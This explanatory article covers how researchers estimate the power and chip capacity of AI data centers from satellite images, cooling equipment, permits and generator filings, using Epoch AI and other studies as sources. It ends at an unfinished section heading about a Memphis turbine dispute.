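# Tracking AI data-center and GPU cluster buildouts from public evidence

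## The chips, buildings and power that trackers count

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which are buildings that house specialized computer chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The largest can draw over a gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts), enough to power a mid-sized city. Their owners and tenants rarely publish how much computing power they have, so outside researchers estimate it from satellite images, permits, utility filings, chip sales and company accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes one of the most detailed public databases, which covers 96 AI data centers around the world.

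People who forecast AI progress watch these sites because computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the growth of compute as easier to forecast than what AI developers will achieve with it, since that growth has been fairly steady for a decade. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to connect the two using the "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. They derived that its growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving one would halve the other. The derivation assumes that experiments, rather than researchers' labor, limit the discovery of better algorithms, and their check on two families of open models is consistent with the theory but doesn't settle whether it is right. If it is even roughly right, a forecaster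 needs to know how much compute developers have, and developers seldom say. When Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on disclosure, training compute was among the topics on which the companies were most opaque. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, had disclosed its training compute in 2024 but did not in 2025. A gigawatt-scale building site, however, is very hard to hide, and it appears well before any model trained there.

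### From chip to data center

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training or running a model. Nvidia sells the most AI chips, which are still called by an older name, graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. The standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in late 2022.

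A server holds several AI chips and their supporting hardware. In the Nvidia DGX H100, eight H100s share a case with two ordinary processors (CPUs), two terabytes of memory, storage drives, network cards and six power supplies. In its next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia made the whole rack into one machine, the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs in a liquid-cooled cabinet. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in such a rack use over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center. This is why new AI sites have so much cooling equipment outside.

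Switches and cables join servers or racks into a cluster, a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job, such as training a model. The reference design in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* starts with a block of eight GB200 racks and scales to 128 racks (9,216 GPUs) or more.

An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that house AI chips and share an owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometers. The buildings may not share a network, so a data center can hold one cluster or several, and its chip count alone is not enough to determine the largest job it can run.

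### From bare land to running chips

Construction crews first clear and level the land, then build the shell, which consists of foundations, a steel frame, walls and a roof. Around the shell they install the power and cooling equipment, usually a substation to connect to the grid, rows of diesel backup generators, and chillers or cooling towers to remove the chips' heat. Some sites add gas turbines to generate their own electricity. Inside, workers fit out the halls, bring in the racks and connect the network. The site then begins to operate, generally one building at a time, so a large campus can have chips running at one end and bare foundations at the other.

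Once a data center has a roof, observers can't see the fit-out from above. Epoch AI assumes by default that the building will start operating 150 days after the roof is finished, and pushes the date back if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. The full sequence takes around two years at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses Oracle's hardware, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

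In April 2026, the seven US sites of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, were at almost every stage of development. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes some cleared land in Ohio, foundation work in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, roofing at two Texas sites, and working chips only at a third Texas site, Abilene.

Announced dates can refer to different milestones. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, others when the first cluster comes online. A developer's "delivery" date can be earlier than either, since it may mark only when the tenant takes over a finished building.

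### Power and the conversion formulas

Trackers can use electrical power to estimate how many machines a data center can run. The cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough idea of how much power the machines inside can use, and chip makers publish how much power each of their machines needs.

IT power is the peak electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power is the peak for the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE.

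IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip is the server's maximum power divided by the number of AI chips in it. Nvidia rates the eight-chip DGX H100 at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, although an H100 alone uses at most 700 watts. For the GB200 rack, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* gives 132 kW, or 1,833 watts for each of the 72 GPUs.

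IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches between racks and the machines that manage the cluster. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip. The figure can be reconstructed from Nvidia's reference design, which specifies 1.2 megawatts (MW) for a block of eight racks. At 132 kW each, the racks total 1.056 MW, and dividing 1.2 by 1.056 gives about 1.14. One vendor's design for one kind of rack is fairly weak support for a figure that Epoch AI also applies to Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch AI's later model, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), uses a range of about 1.00 to 1.35 for Nvidia systems, with 1.14 as the middle value.

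For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest data center owners, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless a particular site gives reason to differ. Epoch AI explains that 1.4 is roughly the average of the Uptime Institute's 1.44 for data centers over 30 MW and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis's 1.35 for sites with Nvidia chips. Ordinary PUE divides the energy a site uses over some period by the energy its computing equipment uses, and Google averaged 1.09 on that measure in 2025. Peak PUE compares capacities instead, and should be somewhat higher because the cooling has to handle the hottest days. With all overheads included, the AI chips account for only about 41% of a GB200 site's facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

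The other conversion turns different chips into a common unit of computing capacity. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one H100, measured by peak throughput on 8-bit numbers:

H100e = total 8-bit operations per second / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The formula divides by the H100's peak performance. It uses 8-bit numbers because, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use them.

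A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 1,275 watts each and an overhead factor of 1.14, needs about 145 MW of IT power. The whole site needs about 203 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or about 174 MW if a hyperscaler runs it at a peak PUE of 1.2. A cluster of 110,000 GB200 chips, at 1,833 watts each and the same overhead, needs about 230 MW of IT power. At about 2.53 H100e per chip, it comes to about 278,000 H100e.

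| | 100,000 H100s | 110,000 GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| IT power | 145 MW | 230 MW |
| Facility power at peak PUE 1.4 | 203 MW | 322 MW |
| Computing capacity | 100,000 H100e | 278,000 H100e |
| H100e per MW of IT power | 688 | 1,211 |

The last row matters most in practice. Trackers often know a site's power before they know its chips, so they estimate the number of chips by running the first formula backwards, dividing IT power by the server power per chip and the overhead. A 230 MW site would hold about 158,000 H100s or 110,000 GB200s, and the GB200s would have 76% more computing capacity. Assuming the wrong chip generation can therefore make a capacity estimate badly wrong even when the power figure is exact.

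The same effect shows up at the top of Epoch AI's database. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Trainium chips, has the most IT power of any site listed, at 1,037 MW, and a computing capacity of about 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more capacity, about 1,112,000 H100e.

### Where the units mislead

Companies often quote gigawatts without specifying IT or facility power. The developer Vantage describes its Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as 1.4 GW, meaning IT power. Epoch AI estimates the facility power at about 2 GW, given the hot summers and the type of cooling. Across all 96 sites in the database, IT power totals 15.1 GW and facility power totals 19.6 GW. Sometimes outsiders can't be sure which figure a company means. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives 90% odds that this was IT power, partly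 because the industry quotes IT power more often. Also, if the figure were facility power, it would imply surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100e against a central estimate of 1.74 million. This second reason is weaker because it relies on a prior view of what the answer should be.

Data centers also typically use less power than their capacity. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. It drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model with its GPUs almost fully busy, and only about 8.5 kW even in a stress test. This was one server with one cooling setup, so the size of the gap may differ for liquid-cooled racks. Idle time and maintenance lower the average further across a whole site, and Epoch AI puts typical consumption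 at 60% to 80% of capacity. Treating a site's average electricity use as its capacity therefore leads to undercounting its chips.

Planned capacity can be thirty times operating capacity. In April 2026, the seven Stargate sites had over 9 GW planned and 0.3 GW running, all of it in Abilene. Epoch AI first estimated 0.6 GW there, then halved the figure after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW of IT power was live. The database now lists Abilene at 824 MW. Companies also scale back plans as well as delay them. OpenAI, for example, dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW.

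Nvidia usually advertises its chips' speed in a "sparse" mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The "dense" speed, which applies to most real work, is half as high. The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its dense speed is 1,979 trillion, the figure used in the H100e formula. A GB200 rack is advertised at 720 quadrillion, or 10 quadrillion per GPU, and halving that to 5 quadrillion gives the 2.53 H100e above. Using sparse figures for both chips would give the same ratio, but mixing sparse and dense figures doubles or halves it.

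Chip counts are ambiguous because people use "chip" to mean a die, a GPU or a superchip. A Blackwell GPU is one package containing two dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. A GB200 "superchip" is two of those GPUs plus a CPU, so it contains four GPU dies. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading the 110,000 GB200s in the example as superchips would double the answer to about 460 MW and 557,000 H100e.

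Nvidia has added to the confusion by counting each die as a GPU. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, and Sun (2025) repeated the number in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies, so the figure corresponds to 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia planned to count this way from its next generation, Rubin, onward, and to call a rack of 72 packages NVL144.

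### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, but chips also differ in other ways that affect how useful they are, such as memory. Nvidia's H200 is nearly the same as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so it counts as one H100e even though it can hold a much larger model.

These counts also leave out networking. The fastest links join eight GPUs in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 rack, where the GPUs have about 13.4 terabytes of memory in total. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* explains that this helps with large "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many sub-networks, because an operator can spread the sub-networks over dozens of chips without sending data across the slower network between racks. Number formats also matter, because the GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, and 4-bit formats are more common when serving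 a model than when training one.

These differences can add up. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026 in which a B200, a Blackwell GPU, ran one open model at about $0.02 per million tokens (word fragments) of text produced, compared with about $0.09 for an H100. The B200 was roughly 4.5 times cheaper per token, although its peak 8-bit speed is less than 2.6 times the H100's. The comparison somewhat favors the B200, because the two chips ran different software and the B200 delivered text a little more slowly to each user. Still, it suggests that H100e is a safer guide to how large a training run a site could support than to how many users it could serve.

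## Satellite and aerial imagery

### Finding a site

Most searches for a data center start with a company announcement, news report, or online post that gives the city or county but not the address. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts then sometimes find the address in local government documents, often with AI search tools, and sometimes scan the whole area in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county on Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana, and the designs matched.

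This works because large companies tend to reuse their designs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses the same regularity to confirm the locations of hyperscale sites. It relies on large uniform buildings, several buildings of similar size on one campus, and visible electrical equipment. A search for one data center can also reveal others nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

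Finding data centers from scratch is much harder. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to this because many of the buildings look too generic. The Madison County case is consistent with that conclusion, since Epoch AI's analysts already knew the county and the builder.

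### Free and commercial images

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places often and produce free images at 10-meter resolution. These images are detailed and frequent enough to show when crews clear the land and put on the roofs. Epoch AI also uses them to measure the area of a campus by tracing the edge of the cleared land.

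Most equipment is too small to make out in Sentinel-2 images, which have a resolution of 10 meters. The large cooling fans at one Google site are 5.5 meters across, so each would fit inside a single pixel. Commercial satellites reach 30 to 50 centimeters, and the same fan is 11 pixels wide at 50 centimeters and about 18 at 30. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 centimeters or better for identifying a site's main equipment, and finds that the smaller fans on air-cooled units are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 centimeters.

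Airbus, Vantor and other companies sell detailed satellite images. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the area, resolution and seller, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Customers can buy an existing image or order a new one. Google Earth offers many detailed images for free, but users can't choose the dates, and old images are easier to get than current ones. Someone tracking a site on a small budget can therefore follow it on Sentinel-2 and buy a detailed image once the roof is on and there is equipment to count. Clouds can also block the view, mostly in rainy regions.

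### Recognizing a data center from above

Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Some sites also have gas turbines, which look different from the generators.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
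| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks in clusters, with a few very large round fans | Other cooling units with fans on top can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes in rows, with many small fans | The fans may be visible only in the finest images |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in a row along the building, without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks | They can resemble other container-like equipment |
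| Gas turbines | Larger units in rows, with round exhaust stacks and square air inlets | Many sites have no power plant of their own |
| Substation | A gray lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | It may be indoors, or may serve a neighbor |

The combination of features matters because each one can also appear at other kinds of sites. A building with a huge footprint but only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A missing feature is also only weak evidence that a site is not a data center. Operators in the United Arab Emirates sometimes put substations indoors to protect them from the heat, and substations in China often sit inside a rectangular building with only the cables visible.

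These features distinguish data centers from warehouses better than they distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study of how governments could check compliance with an AI treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider it unlikely that satellite images can tell AI data centers from others. AI racks need more cooling than ordinary ones, which helps a little, but a large non-AI site also has chillers, generators and a substation. Epoch AI reduces the problem by mostly limiting its database to sites that began operating in 2024 or later, and by finding out who owns them.

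Software can do some of the searching. A classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 recognized every data center above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who discuss the classifier in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), attribute this pattern to cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility can fit into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building stands out. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

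The 10 MW limit comes from this one analysis, and a detection rate doesn't count false alarms, which could be numerous in a search of a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists still regards automated detection as mostly conceptual. The limit hardly affects the search for the very largest sites. It matters more for estimates of total computing power, since many small sites could add up to a lot.

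Satellite and aerial images are less reliable if someone is trying to hide a cluster. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, and they expect a government could conceal one. For this reason, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining images with inspections of suspect sites. Companies building gigawatt campuses usually don't try to hide the buildings, even when they keep the contents private.

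### Checking announcements against images

Construction visibly changes a site, so analysts can use a series of images to check a company's account of its progress. They can estimate when crews reached each stage and spot pauses, such as the one Epoch AI observed in January 2025 in the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin.

The Federation of American Scientists applied this approach to a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, by comparing the developer's announcements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth. The developer, Khazna Data Centers, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total.

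| Date | Khazna's announcements | Images |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Work has begun, and the site will be operational by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and the beginnings of a road |
| April 2025 | The steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
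| May and June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark foundation layer |
| August 2025 | | Much of the steel in place, but the eastern end still exposed |
| November 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

Satellite imagery supports Khazna's first claim. The company announced the start of work on October 15, 2024, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a clear perimeter.

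The images do not support Khazna's claim about the steel. The April image was taken 18 days before the press release, which leaves a little room for doubt, but later images remove most of it. Workers were apparently still laying slabs in late May and June, and part of the main building had no visible steel in late August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if the phrase refers to the metal frame visible in the images, the announcement was at least four months early.

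The opening date slipped too. The roof was still in progress on November 13, 2025. Epoch AI assumes by default that a site takes 150 days to go from finished roof to operation, so the first chips would start running in April 2026 at the earliest, more than six months after the end of the quarter in which Khazna first promised to open. The later target of December 2026 fits the images much better. One site can't show how often developers exaggerate, but this case shows that a forecaster can catch an implausible date with free images and no site access.

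Images become less informative once construction ends. Epoch AI's June 2026 entry for xAI's Colossus 1, for example, records no major changes since February apart from some new solar panels.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Cooling equipment is usually the most useful thing to count on a finished building, because it has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's Denain explains that cooling is a useful clue to power, which is often hard to find direct information on.

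Epoch AI uses a cooling model to turn this into an estimate. Analysts first identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers release heat largely by evaporating water, while air-cooled chillers blow air over coils. At Stargate Abilene, analysts saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and concluded they were air-cooled chillers.

The analyst then counts the cooling units and the fans on each, and measures the fans or the unit's footprint where that helps. Epoch AI converts these measurements into the cooling capacity of one unit using regressions, which are formulas it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The regression for chillers relies on the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate regression.

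The remaining steps are arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Multiplying IT power by peak PUE then gives facility power.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than computing equipment, such as power supplies and lights. This extra heat means the cooling capacity has to be a bit higher than the IT power. It can still be lower than the facility power, because facility power includes the electricity that runs the cooling equipment. The overhead should therefore be between 1 and the peak PUE.

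SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the electricity that does not go to computing, while electrical losses, lighting and other uses account for the rest. At a peak PUE of 1.2, everything besides computing adds 20% to the IT power. Losses, lighting and other non-cooling uses would then add 4% to 8%, which suggests a non-cooling overhead factor of about 1.06. This is only an approximation because the rule describes electricity consumption rather than peak capacity.

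One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. The model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Dividing by an overhead of 1.06 gives about 200 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 240 MW of facility power.

Epoch AI could check the cooling capacity against a permit document, which lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts:

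144,480 / 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but some of that agreement may be luck, because the permit figure assumes that a tower cools its water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If Google's towers cooled the same flow by 12 degrees, they would remove 20% more heat. The agreement also covers only the cooling capacity, and the later steps add their own uncertainty.

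### How wrong the estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. The heat a unit removes depends on how the operator runs it, including the fan speed, which analysts can't see in a photograph. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it compared its predictions with another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and they were 77% to 118% of that value.

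Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was larger before the tuning, so the range of 77% to 118% probably understates the model's error on new sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

In an additional analysis, Epoch AI found that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a more useful number for a forecaster. For an estimate of 200 MW, the range is about 143 to 280 MW, and one estimate in five would still miss by more. When it launched the database, Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That seems too strong for the cooling model alone. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected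 capacity of 300 MW.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. These also have fans on top, but they reject heat to the air without evaporating water, so fan size relates to capacity differently. An error this large was easy to notice, but a misidentification that made the estimate 50% too high might not have been.

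Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and analysts can't easily make out the cooling system from above, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover these buildings, so for now the group has to base its estimates for them on other evidence. It expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power per square meter.

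Analysts can also estimate a data center's power capacity from its floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* does this using detailed images along with building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. This method doesn't depend on what the cooling looks like. But floor area is only a rough guide to an AI site's power capacity, because AI racks use much more power in the same space than ordinary racks. The maps and images may also be too old to show a new building.

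Substations offer another rough check. At Colossus 1, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists noticed another of roughly the same size and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans, but the utility had already announced them, so the inference was not a blind test. Analysts can also compare results from several methods. Epoch AI compared six estimates for Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building.

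### Aircraft, drones and heat sensors

Aircraft and drones can photograph equipment at centimeter-scale resolution, from the side as well as from above. A flight over Colossus 1 in March 2025 gave a clear view of its gas turbines. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video to identify the exact types of cooling and power equipment, the sort of detail that would have helped at Fairwater. Satellites can pass over a country without its consent, but a government can deny aircraft access to its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. They also note that aerial cameras still show only the outside of a building.

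Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, could help show whether the chips inside a finished building are running, which is hard to tell from ordinary images. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an active data center may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because the chips and the cooling run constantly. An empty hall would presumably warm and cool with the weather. Epoch AI already uses thermal drone images in some cases to help determine when a data center is operational.

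There is less public evidence on thermal satellite images. The best-known example, from the London company SatVu, shows a bitcoin mine rather than an AI data center. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-meter-resolution image of the site in Rockdale, Texas, with heat visible around the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu markets this kind of image to investors who want to know when a site starts operating without waiting for its operator to confirm it.

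That claim comes from the seller, and one image of a bitcoin mine is weak evidence for it. Rockdale is also an easy case. SatVu didn't name the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the town has a mine that uses 700 MW. A better test would compare heat readings from many AI data centers, including partly occupied buildings where only some of the chips are running, against independently confirmed start dates.

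The supply of images has also been a problem. According to the space news outlet Payload, the Rockdale picture came from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That should be enough to tell a warm building from a cold one. But a 5.5-meter cooling fan would be less than two pixels wide, so an analyst would still need an ordinary image to count the equipment.

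Academic research on the subject is at an early stage. Friedland and Holloway (2025) show in *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* how satellites can track the heat from gas flaring at a Texas export terminal over a decade, but they leave changes in the heat signatures of data centers to future work. The Federation of American Scientists also lists thermal imaging as a topic for further research and suggests trying radar, which works through clouds.

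### The objection from Heim and Pilz

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they reasoned that the number of chips, the type of chips and the power consumption are all hard to extract from an image. In its own study, the Federation accepts that satellites can't observe GPUs inside a building, but considers images valuable for independently checking construction progress and visible infrastructure, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

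The Ajman case supports the part of the reply about construction. The evidence on power is more mixed. Epoch AI's cooling model gives a usable estimate of the peak power a site's computing equipment can draw, at least where the cooling is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly. But Heim and Pilz were concerned with consumption, and an analyst can't tell from a count of fans how heavily the chips are used on a given day.

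The objection still holds for the chips themselves. The Federation's study suggests that images of a building's foundations could show how many rows of racks it will hold, which might help estimate the number of chips but would not reveal their generation.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, and projected 395 MW and 904,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by about two thirds, while computing capacity would rise to about 4.5 times its 2026 level. If the ratio of computing capacity to power stayed the same, 395 MW would support only about 332,000 H100e. Most of the projected growth in computing capacity therefore depends on which chips Google installs, and Epoch AI has to infer that from the owner, the opening date and estimates of the chips each company has acquired.

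## Permits and local government records

In the United States, companies have to file documents with state and local governments before they can build and run a data center, and many of these documents are public. They can provide details that satellite images don't show, such as who owns a site or how many buildings a company plans to put on uncleared land. Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on a data center's future, although companies sometimes change their plans.

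### The documents and who holds them

Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. On-site gas turbines need one too, at least when they are permanent. The permit lists each type of engine and its size because regulators have to work out how much pollution the equipment could emit.

| Document | Usual holder | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality permit | State environmental agency or local health department | Number and size of generators and turbines, address, operator |
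| Water or sewer approval | City utility, regional or state agency | Water demand and sometimes cooling capacity, as at Google's Omaha site |
| Building permit or land-use case | City or county | Number, size and layout of buildings |
| Parcel record | County assessor | Legal owner of the land |
| Tax abatement agreement | City or county | Planned buildings, promised investment, deadlines |

Applications often contain more information than permits. Amazon Data Services, Amazon's data center subsidiary, filed one in Maryland that includes generator specification sheets, a zoning letter and a map of the facility. Applications also come earlier. Indiana held a public meeting on Amazon's air permit for New Carlisle almost eight weeks before issuing it.

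Researchers have to search state by state and often county by county. For the New Carlisle permit, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (2024) told residents to open its online Virtual File Cabinet, choose the air quality office and enter the permit's five-digit number. The types of records also vary by state. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records behind one public tracker, which uses state air permits and county land-use cases for Virginia, and regional air district registers and state energy commission dockets for California. Epoch AI's analysts use AI search tools but still have to go through some documents by hand.

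A tax abatement agreement is a contract in which a local government gives up some property tax in return for a promised investment. Epoch AI cites one as a source for Goodnight, a data center the developer Crusoe is building in Texas. Texas law requires these agreements to list the kind, number and location of the proposed improvements, so an agreement can describe a whole campus before construction begins. The agreement must also let the government recover the lost tax if the owner doesn't make the improvements. This makes it somewhat better evidence than a press release, though it may not identify the future tenant or the chips.

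### From generators to megawatts

Operators often buy enough backup generators to run the whole data center at its peak during a power cut. If an analyst assumes that a site follows this practice, the air permit gives an estimate of facility power:

Facility power ≈ (number of generators − spares) × capacity per generator

The permit in the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) allows Amazon to install 234 "critical" emergency generators of 2,750 kW each at one address in New Carlisle. Together they could supply 643.5 MW. The permit also covers 14 smaller generators for uses such as water treatment and the security building, but these add 10.8 MW, so omitting them barely changes the total.

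Spare generators affect the total more. An operator usually installs a few extra in case some fail to start, but this permit doesn't specify how many. It lists nine "house" generators and nine bulk fuel tanks, and the 234 critical generators divide evenly by nine, which suggests nine buildings with 26 critical generators each. One spare per building would leave 225 generators, or 619 MW. If one generator in four were a spare, the total would drop to 483 MW.

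| Assumed spares | Facility power | IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 644 MW | 536 MW |
| 1 in 26 | 619 MW | 516 MW |
| 1 in 4 | 483 MW | 402 MW |

This method is especially useful for Amazon, whose standard buildings have no cooling equipment that analysts can easily count from above. But one permit may cover only part of a site. Epoch AI's database lists 1,037 MW of IT power at New Carlisle, about twice the estimate from this permit. Amazon has a second permit there under a different address, and in September 2026 the company was seeking to add two generators and modify others, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026).

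Adding up every application can instead overestimate a site's power. Amazon told the local television station ABC57, in *The Real Story*, that it had applied for 911 generators across its two New Carlisle campuses. At 2,750 kW each, they would supply about 2.5 GW, though the actual total is somewhat lower because some are smaller. That is roughly double the facility power implied by the database's IT figure, presumably because the applications include buildings that are not running yet.

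### When backup covers only part of the load

The generator method fails if the operator doesn't back up the whole site, which Epoch AI finds is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. The group doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a training run can save its progress and restart after a power cut, so an operator may back up only the cooling, the storage and the systems that serve customers.

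*Construction Permit Application (MKE16/17 Data Center) and Modification of MKE 3B Permit* (2024) proposes two buildings on about 242 acres at Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the site of its Fairwater data center. The proposal includes 39 main generators of 3,000 kW each. The application also lists 39 identical generators at the data center already under construction next door, because regulators treat adjoining sites with one owner as a single source of pollution. The 78 generators total 234 MW.

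Microsoft later said the campus's first phase would need at most 400 MW of electricity, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter*. The generators could supply only 59% of that if the phase included both data centers, and 29% if it included only the one already under construction. In the second case, an analyst relying on the permit would have underestimated the site's electricity needs by more than a factor of three.

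The gap looks even larger at Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The 45 diesel generators in its applications total 87 MW, according to the Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*. Wisconsin Public Radio describes the campus as a $15 billion project. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power including chips, or $12 billion for construction alone. At those averages, $15 billion would pay for about 400 MW with chips or 1,250 MW without them. This is a crude check, but both results are several times what the generators could support.

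For an AI campus, a generator total is closer to a lower bound than an estimate, unless other evidence, such as the cooling equipment, gives a similar number.

### The turbine dispute in Memphis

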